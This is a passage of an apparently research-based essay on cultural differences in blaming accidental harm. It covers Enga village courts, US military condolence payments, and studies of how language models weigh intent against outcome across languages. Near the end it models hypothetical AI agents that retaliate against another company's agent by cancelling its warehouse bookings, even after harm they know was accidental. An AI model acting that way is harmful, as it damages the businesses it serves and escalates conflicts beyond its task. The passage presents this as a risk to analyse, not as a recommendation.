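A better test would vary the society, the situation and the purpose of judgement together. In each of a dozen or more societies, anthropologists would first find out which harms people take seriously, as Sperber recommends, and choose perhaps eight. Every harm would appear in all four combinations of intent and outcome. Some accidental versions would describe the precautions the person had taken, and some would involve a relative or a whole family instead of a stranger. Some participants would decide what the person should pay, others how to punish them, and others whether to work with them again. All participants would also say how careful the person had been.

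Each participant should hear only one version of a given harm. People who hear two versions may try to judge them consistently, as participants did when Kneer and Machery described both mothers to them. The study would therefore need far more people at each site than the 18 to 66 in the ten-society study.

Suppose the intent discounts in two of the societies are 70 and 40 per cent for theft, 60 and 30 for a blow, and 50 and 20 for a poisoned well. The gap is 30 points in every case, which fits a cultural main effect. If the gap were instead 30 points for the well, zero for theft and reversed for the blow, the difference between the societies would depend on the situation.

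The researchers would then compare people who thought the man had been equally careful and were judging for the same purpose. If the gap disappeared, Barrett and Saxe would be right that the two societies differ in how they see the situation. If it remained at about 30 points for every harm, people in one society would give intent less weight in general, and theories such as kinship intensity could be used to try to explain that difference.

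## When people with different rules about accidents have to settle a dispute

Two groups that weigh intent differently may have to reach a settlement after someone dies. They need to agree on whether one side owes the other anything and whether a payment would mean that someone was guilty. The Enga of Papua New Guinea face this problem because they live under both customary courts and Western-style state law. American forces faced it in Iraq and Afghanistan, where they paid the families of civilians they had killed.

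### How an Enga case proceeds

The Enga number about 500,000, and most grow sweet potatoes and raise pigs in the highlands. In *The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts*, the anthropologist Polly Wiessner analysed 333 village court cases that local colleagues had observed since 2008. In 46 per cent of the cases, someone had already retaliated violently. Neighbours then persuaded the two sides to talk, and if that failed, the dispute could move through several courts.

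| Court | What it handles | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| "Worry" court | New disputes, which local leaders mediate on the spot | Whatever both sides accept |
| Village court | Theft, marriage disputes, injuries, property damage, debts | Up to 1,000 kina (about $330), fines, up to six months in jail |
| Operation Mekim Save | Disputes that could start a war between clans | Compensation without limit |
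| District and national courts | Anything up to murder | Fines and prison |

A village court meets outdoors, with at least five magistrates and a crowd of 30 to more than 200 people. A hearing takes one to three hours, and anyone may offer evidence or an opinion. In 36 per cent of the 311 cases that Wiessner analysed in detail, the defendant or both parties accepted responsibility. Witnesses come forward fairly readily because they expect a settlement that won't provoke revenge.

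The magistrates set compensation according to the harm, and intent usually doesn't count. Wiessner summarises the rule as "harm inflicted, deliberate or not, must be rectified". For property, they award the value of the loss and add nothing for theft or negligence. Some owners leave their pigs untied in the hope that they will feed in a neighbour's garden. If a pig eats 200 kina's worth of sweet potatoes, its owner owes 200 kina, whether he left it loose on purpose or the rope broke. The intent discount for compensation is therefore zero, as it was for the broken bucket in Madagascar.

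The community decides how much the wrongdoer finally pays. Wiessner's team followed up 42 settlements and found that people paid more than the court ordered in 27 and less in 10. Nobody paid less after an assault, because an unsatisfied victim might start a fight. When people adjust the amount, they consider the injury, the history between the two sides, and the wrongdoer's record and ability to pay. Most wrongdoers get help with the payment, from about three major contributors on average. Distant relatives and people outside the family make up 39 per cent of these helpers. In three of the 42 cases nobody helped, because the wrongdoer was stingy, uncooperative or a repeat offender.

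A man's character therefore affects how much of the compensation he pays himself, even where his intention doesn't affect the total. Someone who injures a neighbour once may pay little of his own money. If he does it repeatedly, his supporters stop helping him pay, without anyone having to prove what he was thinking on any one occasion.

Village courts seem to hand offenders over to the state less often than Barrett and Saxe suggest. In the 333 cases, the magistrates never called the police or recommended jail, and Wiessner says only that troublemakers may move to the cities or eventually end up in the formal system. Serious cases don't always go to the state either. Of the 533 cases the researchers observed at Operation Mekim Save, 48 were murders, 36 were accidental deaths or third-degree murders, and 20 concerned compensation for traffic deaths. In theory this court has no authority over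 murder, but its other task is to prevent war, so it hears murder cases when people refuse to take them to a state court.

### Effects on violence

Young Enga men began fighting with guns in 1990, and over the next two decades about 500 wars killed 4,816 people. The University of Utah's *How Tribal Courts Can End War* (2012) gives the average number of deaths per war.

| Period | Deaths per war |
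|---|---|
| Before colonial rule | 3.7 |
| 1991–1995 | 19 |
| 1996–2000 | 17 |
| 2001–2005 | 10 |
| 2006–2010 | 5 |

The number of wars kept rising until about 2009, so for most of this period people were getting better at stopping wars early rather than at preventing them. Wiessner and Pupu, in *Toward peace*, attribute much of the improvement to elder leaders who adapted customary institutions, including the courts. In the intertribal court, 98 per cent of cases ended in a compensation order, a mediated settlement or an agreement to negotiate. This somewhat overstates the court's success, since an agreement to negotiate may come to nothing. Wiessner also credits economic exhaustion and Christianity. Their effects are hard to separate from those of the courts, because people turned to the courts when they were tired of fighting.

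The improvement did not last. According to the conflict database UCDP, clashes had killed hundreds of people in the region by the end of August 2023. The tribes signed a ceasefire in September, but the fighting resumed in February 2024 with a massacre in Wapenamanda. They signed peace accords that July, but fighting broke out again in Wapenamanda in August 2025. ReliefWeb's *Enga Province, Papua New Guinea* (2026) describes sustained, low-intensity warfare in which armed groups systematically target civilians.

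Wiessner and Pupu had warned of a relapse because they thought that as Enga society grew, people would become less willing to pay for kinsmen they barely knew. Guns, money from politicians and hired gunmen have also changed the wars, so the relapse doesn't show that compensation never worked. But it suggests that a settlement needs people who can still enforce it months later. Kipongi, Forsyth and Dinnen (2025), in *Slow peacebuilding to prevent the outbreak of fighting following peace*, recommend local monitors who can respond to minor breaches of an agreement before they grow.

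They also suggest a way to combine customary and state ideas of responsibility. State law can't detain a leader for what his clansmen do, but he could volunteer money as a guarantee that he won't support violence, and lose it if he does. This would use the influence of leaders, who traditionally organised compensation, without declaring them guilty of someone else's crime.

This is only indirect evidence about accidents, because most deaths in war are deliberate. It matters because an accidental death can also lead to war if the two clans fail to settle it.

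### One death under two laws

Customary and state courts may both claim jurisdiction over the same killing. In August 2026, Jimal reported in *Enga Provincial Police Command Welcomes 50 Years Combine Imprisonment Against a Man* that a man from Laiagam had received sentences totalling 50 years with hard labour for two killings. A ruling like this decides whether the killer was guilty but doesn't compensate the victims' families. According to Wiessner, many Enga regard punishment as a double loss because the victim gets nothing and the community alienates someone who might have been useful to it.

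A customary settlement often replaces a state one. The University of Utah reports that only 10 per cent of cases in the district courts end in a fine or jail. In the rest, the court dismisses the case because witnesses fail to appear, or the parties withdraw it and go to the intertribal court. Some witnesses are afraid to testify, and lawyers are expensive. The 10 per cent figure covers all kinds of cases, so the share may be different for killings.

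If both systems act, the killer's relatives may pay a large sum and then see him imprisoned as well. Whether that is unfair depends on what the payment was for. If it compensated for the loss, it doesn't overlap with a prison sentence, which punishes guilt. An American court can likewise award damages against a driver whom another court has sent to prison. But if the clans understood the payment as settling the whole matter, the prosecution breaks their agreement.

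If state judges treated paying compensation as a confession, a driver's clan might refuse to pay after a fatal accident for fear of helping to convict him, and the dead person's clan might take revenge. The state could reduce this risk by making such payments inadmissible as evidence of guilt, and it could still prosecute a murderer on other evidence.

### American payments in Iraq and Afghanistan

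American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan paid civilians for deaths, injuries and property damage that they or their allies had caused in combat. Some of these deaths were accidents. Others were mistakes of fact, as when a soldier fired on a car he wrongly believed was about to attack. *Military Operations* (2007), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes two programmes with similar purposes. *Solatia* were token payments that followed local custom and expressed remorse or sympathy. Condolence payments also expressed sympathy, but came from a separate fund that Congress provided for commanders. Neither was an admission of fault or legal liability.

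| | Death | Serious injury | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solatia, Iraq, from 2004 | $2,500 | $1,500 | – |
| Solatia, Afghanistan | about $2,336 | about $467 | about $236 |
| Condolence payments, Iraq, September 2004 | $2,500 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Condolence payments, Iraq, from November 2004 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 |

In Iraq, from April 2006, a general could approve payments of up to $10,000 in extraordinary cases. For fiscal years 2003 to 2006, the Department of Defense reported about $1.9 million in solatia and more than $29 million in condolence payments.

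A case usually began when a soldier gave the family a claims card or the family approached the military. A military lawyer or purchasing officer checked the family's account against the unit's reports and recommended an amount. Trusted local lawyers and interpreters advised on what property was worth. The commander then decided whether to pay. In Afghanistan, the rules required units to pay solatia within 48 hours of the incident, and officers usually delivered the money in person.

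Commanders told GAO that they considered the severity of the injury, the type of damage, local prices and local culture. They did not list the soldier's intention. The army thus set payments in much the same way as the Enga magistrates, even though intent matters a great deal under its own law. It could do this without calling its soldiers criminals because the payments carried no finding of fault. Commanders occasionally even paid for harm that insurgents had caused, such as an injury to a child when American troops cleared an insurgent bomb.

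But American law still affected how much a family could receive. The Foreign Claims Act covered harm that American personnel caused outside combat, such as road accidents and negligent shootings, and claims commissions could award up to $100,000. The family of a man killed by an army truck on an ordinary journey could claim up to 40 times the usual maximum for a man whom soldiers shot by mistake during a battle. Despite the legal distinction, a family that judges by outcome would see the same loss in both deaths.

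The State Department had a third programme, for Iraqis harmed in incidents involving its security guards. It did consider how far the guards or the Iraqis were at fault, and anyone who accepted a payment gave up all further claims against the government, its employees and its contractors. This protected the government from having to settle twice, but a family who suspected murder had to choose between taking the money and keeping the chance to prove their case in a later claim. The programme had approved only eight claims, totalling $26,000, since the start of fiscal year 2006.

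GAO's criticisms were mainly about records. Units disagreed about how to classify property damage, and the Department of Defense accepted GAO's recommendation to clarify the rules. Nobody counted how many requests commanders had refused. The department's reports to Congress did not separate deaths from injuries, so readers could not tell how many families had received money for a death. Condolence payments in Iraq fell by 66 per cent between fiscal years 2005 and 2006, from $21.5 million to $7.3 million, and the department did not analyse why. Commanders also had no duty to pay, so two families with the same loss could receive different treatment.

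The audit is poor evidence of whether the payments satisfied anyone. GAO interviewed officials and military units but no recipients, and mentions only that some Iraqis may not have reported incidents or accepted payments. The amounts give some reason to doubt that recipients were satisfied. In GAO's example, a family who lost two members when American forces hit their car could receive at most $7,500, made up of $2,500 for each death and up to $2,500 for the car. The military raised the limit for property to give commanders more flexibility, but a bereaved family might well be insulted that the limit for a car was the same as for a person.

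### Why leaving blame open can work, and when it fails

Barrett and Saxe argue that compensation without a finding of blame may be the best way to restore peace when intent is hard to establish and both sides are valued members of the same group. In an invented example, a driver kills a child from another clan and says it was an accident. His clan will pay up to 12 pigs if paying leaves the question of his guilt open, but only 4 if it counts as a confession, which would bring disgrace and perhaps prison. The child's clan will keep the peace for at least 10. The clans can therefore settle on 10 to 12 pigs if payment doesn't count as a confession. The driver's clan can regard the payment as generosity after an accident, while the child's clan regards it as the settlement of a debt.

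Now suppose that the child's clan also wants an admission of fault, and would accept 10 pigs with one but demand 15 without one. The driver's clan will pay at most 4 pigs if it has to admit fault and 12 if it doesn't, so no settlement is possible.

The Enga court leaves the wrongdoer's intention unresolved but establishes who caused the harm and who must make amends. Wiessner describes accepting liability and restoring respect as essential to the system. The American payments left liability unresolved too, which made it easier for an officer to pay but may have denied some families the acknowledgment that mattered most to them. People who believe that causing a death creates a debt may care little whether the soldier meant it, but still want him or his commander to acknowledge the debt. An officer who offers money out of sympathy while denying that he owes it rejects their rule as well as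 an accusation of murder.

Where payment implies guilt, as it does in Mount Hagen, a foreigner who pays after an accident only to express sympathy may seem to admit to a wrong. Both sides therefore need to say what the payment means before anyone hands it over.

Leaving blame open can also protect people who do harm on purpose. Domestic violence featured in 55 per cent of the marriage complaints in Wiessner's sample, and men started it in 78 per cent of those cases. Magistrates try hard to keep couples with children together. They do grant divorces, sometimes because a woman's life is in danger, but a wife who accepts compensation and goes home may be no safer. To someone who judges by intent, settling repeated beatings as if they were accidents ignores the fact that they were deliberate.

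How well a payment prevents further harm depends partly on who pays it. An Enga man's relatives have a reason to restrain him, because they may have to contribute again. In the American case, the government paid, and the soldier who fired paid nothing. Commanders told GAO that they used other reports, not the payment records, to decide whether to change their operations. A family who accepted the money could not assume that it would make soldiers more careful.

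## Which weighting AI models learn from their training data

People learn how to judge accidents from those around them. Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly by predicting what comes next in an enormous collection of writing. Some societies have contributed far more of that writing than others. If most of the writers excuse accidents, a model may excuse them too, even when answering someone whose neighbours would not.

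There seems to be no published test of whether language or culture changes how much a model reduces blame for unintended harm. For now, the evidence is indirect and comes from two separate groups of studies, one on how models respond to intent and outcome, and the other on how their moral answers vary with language and country.

### How a weighting could get in

*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta built the model Llama 2. Meta first trained it on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 89.7 per cent of them in English. Meta then trained it on 27,540 sample questions and answers. Finally, people rated the model's answers, and Meta adjusted it to produce more of what they preferred.

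The first stage of training probably favours the views of English speakers, but not all of those views are Western. Many Indians and Nigerians write in English, and so did many of the ethnographers who described strict liability.

Human ratings could also affect the weighting. If raters consistently preferred answers that forgave an honest mistake, the model would produce more such answers, whatever the balance of the original text. But ratings don't reliably bring a model closer to ordinary moral opinion. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The version trained on human ratings agreed with people on 20 per cent of moral dilemmas, and the version without that training on 32 per cent. The comparison used only 62 dilemmas, so chance could explain some of the gap.

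Some companies also write principles for their models. During training, Anthropic had Claude 2.1 criticise and revise its own answers against a list of principles. A principle can affect how a model judges accidents without mentioning them. "Give people the benefit of the doubt" would tend to raise the intent discount, and "take every harm seriously" would tend to lower it. In a small sample of explanations, Nie and colleagues noticed that an early Claude model, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to make the same choice regardless of the story's circumstances. They suggest that written principles may be the reason.

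Finally, the user's prompt can change a model's answer. When Nie and colleagues put a description of an invented person, such as a liberal activist, before each dilemma, GPT-3.5's agreement with human participants ranged from 18.5 to 37.1 per cent depending on the description. The language of the prompt may have a similar effect.

### Tests of intent and outcome

Nie and colleagues took 144 stories about causes and 62 moral dilemmas from published psychology experiments and collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each from people. They gave the same stories and dilemmas to models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and classed each set of answers as yes, no or ambiguous. Even GPT-4 matched the human result for only 43 per cent of the causal stories and 42 per cent of the dilemmas.

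Only the causal stories varied whether the person knew what he was doing, and the question about them was who caused the outcome, not who deserved blame. The dilemmas varied a related factor, whether a harm was a means to the person's goal or a side effect of it. People generally find side effects more permissible, but no model showed a clear preference for them. A foreseen side effect isn't an accident, but the result suggests that these early models gave little weight to at least one fact about what a person was trying to do.

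Almeida and colleagues came closer to the problem of accidents. They repeated eight psychological studies with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 and Google's Gemini Pro. In one of them, a person behaves identically in two versions of a story, but harm results in only one. Among people who read a single version, the harm changed judgements by at most 0.83 standard deviations. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the changes ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. (Gemini Pro gave only 28 usable answers out of 100, too few for a fair comparison.)

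These figures may overstate how much outcomes affected the models' answers. Each effect is divided by the standard deviation of the answers, which is small for a model because it gives much the same answer each time it is asked a question. The average standard deviation was 0.88 for the models and 1.62 for people. If people's answers had varied as little as the models' did, the largest human effect would have been about 1.5 (0.83 × 1.62 / 0.88). The smaller spread is therefore enough to explain the smallest of the models' effects, but probably not the largest, unless the answers to those questions were even more uniform than average.

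In another version of the experiment, participants saw both outcomes before judging either. People rated the two cases as almost equally negligent, but the outcome still affected blame and punishment. GPT-4 followed the same pattern and Claude 2.1 exaggerated it, as these effects of outcome (in standard deviations) show.

| Claude 2.1's judgement | One outcome shown | Both outcomes shown |
|---|---|---|
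| Negligence | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Recklessness | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Blame | 4.47 | 6.37 |
| Punishment | 2.86 | 5.62 |

For Llama 2, most of the effects, including the effect on negligence, grew when it was shown both outcomes. The three models had all presumably learned from a great deal of English text, yet they responded to the same change in three different ways, so the language of the training text can't alone determine how much outcomes affect a model's judgments.

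The stories did not vary what the person intended, so they can't show how much a lack of intent reduces blame. Another of the eight studies shows that judgments of intent can themselves depend on whether the outcome is harmful. In its story, the chairman of a company approves a programme to make money and says he doesn't care about its effect on the environment. In the original study, 82 per cent of people said he had brought about the effect intentionally when it was harmful, compared with 23 per cent when it was beneficial. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro called the harm intentional every time and the benefit unintentional every time.

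A model that labels harmful effects as intentional more readily than people do may condemn an unwanted harm severely, and so seem to give intent little weight. The Yasawans' ratings were ambiguous in the same way, because the Yasawans doubted that the accidents were accidents. Anyone measuring how much a model reduces blame for unintended harm should therefore also ask it whether the act was intentional. Models may also disagree with each other about intent. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), the correlation between GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's judgments was 0.63 for whether an act was permissible but only 0.30 for whether the agent had intended the harm.

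### Newer models

All the models described so far date from 2023 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them several times. Studies of later models show how an attempt to measure the discount could go wrong, though they don't measure it themselves.

A few words can turn a deliberate blow into an accident, and models sometimes miss small changes in wording that matter to people. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, gave ratings close to people's on 30 familiar moral scenarios. But people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightly convicted prisoners than of wrongly convicted ones, while the models rated the two campaigns about the same. A model that overlooked the word "tripped" in the same way would blame an accidental blow as much as a deliberate one, and we could infer nothing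 about its values from that.

Verdicts that excuse everyone are also unstable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 on conflicts described by one of the people involved. Altering the text changed 54.0 per cent of verdicts that no one was at fault, but only 8.9 per cent of verdicts that the other person was at fault. "No one at fault" is the natural verdict on a pure accident, so a discount for lack of intent measured with one wording could be quite different with another.

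In the same study, narrators who criticised themselves received more blame, and those who tried to justify themselves tended to as well. The second result resembles the distrust of excuses that Rumsey found among the Ku Waru, but models could have learned it from English-speaking writers, who are also suspicious of people who defend themselves.

A model may also match people's verdicts while attributing different motives. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, gave five models a story about a doctor who either reports fraudulent billing or keeps quiet. Like the 867 people in two earlier samples, the models generally rated the doctor who reported it more favorably. But in the sample used for the comparison, reporting did not raise people's ratings of the doctor's wish to help others (a change of −0.01 on a six-point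 scale), while it raised the models' ratings by 0.65 to 3.52 points. The models also attributed less hostility to the doctor, by 1.07 points on average.

The doctor's story isn't about an accident, but if the same tendency extends to accidents, a model might assign little blame for them because it assumes that people mean well. Its discount would then seem high even though it gave intent no more weight than a suspicious villager does. A test would have to state the person's motive, as McNamara and colleagues did on Yasawa.

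The most recent work separates some of the right factors. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) breaks down judgements of responsibility and blame by intention, foreknowledge and control, among other things, for models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. To compare cultures this way, researchers would need to collect ratings for deliberate harm, accidental harm and no violation in several languages.

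### The same dilemma in different languages

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 openly downloadable models on four sets of moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Some of the models, such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, date from 2026. For one set of questions, speakers of each language supplied the answers that counted as correct, so the models could score well without reproducing American opinion.

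The models still did best in English. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.75 against speakers' answers in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On a set of questions written and answered in Chinese, they did slightly better in Russian and English than in Chinese.

The models' low score in Hindi may mean that they impose Western values on Hindi speakers, or that they understand Hindi less well. The two explanations would be hard to tell apart in a study of accidents, because a model that misread the sentence about the accident would condemn the person as if he had acted deliberately. Its discount would then be lower in Hindi than in English, just as Laurin and Plaks found a lower discount among Hindus than Protestants, but the cause would be the misreading and not Hindu morality. Asking the model first what happened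 and whether it was deliberate would expose this error.

Farid and colleagues also examined the explanations generated by one model, Qwen3.5-27B, for its answers. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their consequences, was the most common kind in English, Arabic, Russian and every other language tested except Hindi, where reasoning about duties was more common. Utilitarian reasoning can still excuse someone who could not have foreseen the harm, since punishing them may do no good.

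The researchers then traced more than 26,000 responses back to training text. Only about 3 per cent of the wording was copied directly, though the types of source that related passages came from varied by language. A model therefore probably generalises its view of accidents from many passages rather than repeating a sentence memorised from an English-language source. This makes the view harder to predict from the amount of text in each language.

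The language of a story and the language a model reasons in can each affect its judgment. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) measured these effects separately in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*. They collected 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and adapted 1,048 from a Chinese source. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, judged each dilemma in English and in Chinese, reasoning in each language both times. Changing the language of the story shifted the share of harsh verdicts by 3.5 percentage points on average, and changing the language of the reasoning shifted it by 7.2.

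Translating the questions may therefore do little to adapt a model to a place if the model still reasons in English. But the ratio is an average over one pair of languages, and in four of the nine models the balance between the two effects differed between the Reddit dilemmas and the Chinese ones.

The models were also more lenient than people. Thirteen of them, tested in matching languages, condemned the writer in an average of 39.6 per cent of the Reddit dilemmas, compared with 53.6 per cent for Reddit users. For the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 29.7 and 50 per cent. Most models were even more lenient in Chinese. In the human studies, Chinese participants judged accidental harm more harshly than Euro-Americans did, so the models' difference between languages may seem to be the reverse of the human one.

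However, these dilemmas mix many kinds of conduct, and a model that is more lenient overall may still discount blame for accidents as much as its users do. For example, it could assign half as much blame as they do to both accidents and deliberate harms, which would leave the ratio between the two unchanged.

### What models predict about other countries

Another way to look for cultural differences is to ask a model in English what people in a given country believe. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with two international surveys. The World Values Survey covered 19 topics, such as divorce and cheating on taxes, in 55 countries, and a Pew survey covered eight topics in 39 countries. For most models, the researchers measured how much more likely the model was to continue a sentence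 about a country with words such as "always justifiable" than with "never justifiable".

The correlation with the World Values Survey was 0.44 for Google's Gemma 2, 0.04 for Llama 3.3 and −0.33 for Llama 2. Both Llama models are much larger than Gemma 2, so size alone did not help. GPT-4o, which gave its ratings directly as numbers, was among the models that did better. Even a high correlation could come mostly from differences between topics, because a model that predicted the world's average opinion of each topic for every country would correlate well with the survey without capturing how countries differ.

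In a second study, *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025), Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues examined those differences directly. The average variance between countries was 0.075 in the World Values Survey but between 0.004 and 0.021 in the models' answers, so the models made countries seem much more alike than they are. The models were tiny even by the standards of the time, and one, GPT-2, dates from 2019, so this is poor evidence about current chatbots.

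Later models show a hint of the same flattening. Wu and Dreher matched GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models to two human samples by age, sex and student status, and used the version of the story each sample had heard. The models' ratings of the doctor's sense of duty differed by at most 0.07 points between the two matched sets, compared with 0.34 between the human samples. However, age and student status aren't culture, and the human samples also differed in other ways. The surveys also don't ask about accidents, so a model could reproduce differences between Nigerians' and Swedes' views on divorce without reproducing any differences in how they judge accidental harm.

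### A simple mixture, and why it may mislead

Suppose that a model simply averaged the discounts in its training text. For judgements of badness, the discount was 0.46 among the North Americans in the Fijian study and 0.26 among Yasawans. If people like the first group wrote 95 per cent of the text and people like the second wrote 5 per cent, the model's discount would be

0.95 × 0.46 + 0.05 × 0.26 = 0.45

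With equal shares it would be 0.36. The first model would almost match the North American weighting and be 19 points too forgiving by Yasawan standards. The second would be off by 10 points for both groups.

A real model might not average at all. Almeida and colleagues found that models often gave the same answer every time to questions that divide people. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of medical decisions, also found that individual models often repeated their most common response. A model that always gives the most likely answer would have a discount of 0.46 in this example whether North Americans wrote 95 per cent of the text or 60 per cent. Adding Yasawan text would make no difference until it became the majority, when the discount would drop straight to 0.26.

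The mixture of topics could also matter more than the mixture of cultures, because the weight of intent depends on the situation. In Giffin and Lombrozo's American study, the discount for honestly misinformed offenders was 0.23 for strict-liability crimes and 0.66 for the others. An entirely American collection of text in which 80 per cent of the cases were strict-liability crimes would average 0.32, and one with the proportions reversed would average 0.57. That gap is nearly three times as large as the one between 0.45 and 0.36.

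A good model would infer the kind of case from details in the prompt rather than apply either average to every crime. It might also infer the culture if the prompt mentioned a village court or a clan. The balance of the training text should therefore matter most when a prompt gives few clues, as when someone asks whether a man who broke a neighbour's canoe by accident did anything wrong.

Even with clues, a model may treat another society's rule as a fact about that society rather than a rule to apply. It could correctly answer a student's question about how Enga magistrates set compensation, then tell an Enga man whose pig has broken into a garden that he owes less because its rope snapped.

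Text is also a poor record of how people deal with accidents. Someone who accidentally breaks a neighbour's bucket and pays for it has no reason to write about it, while a killing that leads to a trial may prompt many newspaper articles about intent. Yasawans and Samoans seldom discuss intentions even in speech. Written opinions about blame will therefore come mostly from places where people like to argue about motives, rather than places where they settle the matter with a payment.

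Models can show a similar gap between opinion and action. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, models agreed with people about whether patients were responsible for their harmful behaviour, but gave that responsibility less weight when judging whether a patient deserved to lose access to treatment. The size of the gap varied a good deal between models. A discount calculated from what a model writes about blame might therefore be a bad guide to the compensation it would recommend.

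### Learning from what people do

An AI system could instead learn from behaviour. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried this with inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a program a reward function, which assigns points to situations, and the program learns to collect points. The inverse method infers a reward function that would explain people's actions. The program can then use that function in situations it has never observed.

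The researchers recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino, to play an online cooking game. Each player earned points by delivering onion soup. A second cook, secretly controlled by a computer, had to walk further for onions. Players could leave an onion on a bridge for the other cook, but this took time. In the first round, Latino players shared 0.24 onions per soup on average and White players shared 0.14.

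The agents trained on each group's play reproduced the difference. The one trained on Latino players put a higher value on the other cook having an onion, and it still favoured sharing more than the other agent did in six new kitchen layouts. The same agent also donated more often in a different task, in which the agents could keep money or donate it to a poorer agent.

This is a modest demonstration. The researchers told the program that an onion in the game corresponded to money in the new task, and they didn't check whether Latino people donate more than White people in that task. The groups also overlapped heavily. According to *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), an earlier version of the paper by Oliveira and colleagues, gender, age, race and political views together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in sharing. Players who received help in the second round shared about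 twice as much in the third, and by then the difference between the groups was no longer significant. An agent trained on the third round would therefore have learned much less about cultural differences from the same people.

The method probably would not carry over to blame without major changes. The reward function in the game depends on where the onions are, which anyone can see, but an accidental harm and a deliberate one may leave the world in the same state. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only behaviour and did not ask about players' beliefs or intentions.

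Suppose an agent observes 100 cases of broken buckets, half of them deliberate, in a village in Madagascar where people pay 20 for breaking a bucket deliberately and 10 for breaking it by accident. If the agent records only the breakage and the payment, it will learn to charge the average, 15, in every case. Its discount for accidents will then be zero, while the villagers' is 0.5. To learn the villagers' rule, the agent would need to record whether the person stumbled into the bucket or kicked it, and in a disputed case it would have to decide whom to believe.

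Even a complete record of payments would show only how people settle cases. An agent that watched Enga magistrates would learn that compensation doesn't depend on intent. It might wrongly conclude that the Enga think no worse of a man who injures someone on purpose, unless it also noticed that relatives stop helping a repeat offender to pay. Oliveira and colleagues give a similar warning about the Maasai of East Africa, who play an economic trust game differently when the experimenter presents it as part of a local gift-giving tradition. They also point out that an agent can learn a community's prejudices. If villagers forgave their cousins' accidents but not migrants' accidents, the agent would learn to do the same.

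A variation on the cooking game could test whether agents apply what they learn about blame to new tasks. One player would knock over another's soup, sometimes on purpose and sometimes because the controls visibly slipped, and the victim could then take away some of that player's points. Researchers could train one agent on data from Yasawan players and another on data from Indo-Fijian players, since these two groups differ more in how they judge accidents than most groups compared so far. They would then ask both agents, and people from both communities, to do a new task, such as setting the payment for a damaged boat.

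## When AI agents with different rules about accidents interact

Suppose two companies share a warehouse, and each has an AI agent that books loading bays for its lorries. A fault makes one agent overwrite the other's booking. The second agent can ignore this or retaliate by cancelling one of the first agent's bookings. If the two agents have learned different intent discounts, they may disagree about whether retaliation is justified, and that disagreement may do much more damage than the lost booking.

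### How sure an agent has to be

Let H be the condemnation that a harm draws if it is deliberate, and d the agent's intent discount. A certain accident then draws H(1 − d). If the agent puts the probability of an accident at q, its condemnation is the average of the two cases:

q × H(1 − d) + (1 − q) × H = H(1 − dq)

Suppose the agent retaliates whenever this exceeds a threshold T. It then holds back only if

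q ≥ (1 − T/H) / d

The discounts for badness calculated from the Fijian study are 0.46 for North Americans and 0.26 for Yasawans. If H = 1 and T = 0.6, an agent with the North American discount (an intent-weigher) holds back once it is 87 per cent sure that the harm was accidental. An agent with the Yasawan discount (an outcome-weigher) retaliates even when it is certain that the harm was accidental, because its condemnation is still 0.74, which is above T.

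Any agent whose d is below 1 − T/H, here 0.4, will punish a harm it knows was accidental. Better records or more honest explanations can't prevent this, because they only raise q. They can help with smaller harms, as the table shows for T = 0.6.

| Size of harm (H) | Certainty the intent-weigher needs | Certainty the outcome-weigher needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or less | None | None |
| 0.7 | 31% | 55% |
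| 0.8 | 54% | 96% |
| 1.0 | 87% | Retaliates regardless |
| 1.2 | Retaliates regardless | Retaliates regardless |

The threshold of 0.6 is invented. The two agents disagree about a proven accident of size 1 only if they share a threshold between 0.54 and 0.74. With a lower threshold, both retaliate, and with a higher one, neither does.

Even the intent-weigher's 87 per cent threshold is hard to meet. Without evidence about the particular incident, it must rely on its partner's record, and it will forgive only if the partner's harms are accidental nearly seven times as often as deliberate.

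People also differ in whether they punish known accidents. In *It's the thought that counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. A computer reversed one move in eight. When players could see what their partners had intended, they cooperated about as much as in games without errors, and more than two thirds ignored outcomes. But when cooperation brought only small gains, about 15 per cent punished partners they knew had defected by accident.

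A one-off game gave a different result. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*, one player chose which of three dice would determine how some money was divided, and a second player could then raise or lower the first player's share. Of the 30 second players, 11 responded to the outcome alone, 14 to both outcome and intention, and none to intention alone. The other five gave the same response every time. Intentions are more useful in a repeated game because they help to predict the partner's next move. An AI agent may likewise differ in how far it excuses accidents by regular partners and by strangers.

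### A hundred rounds

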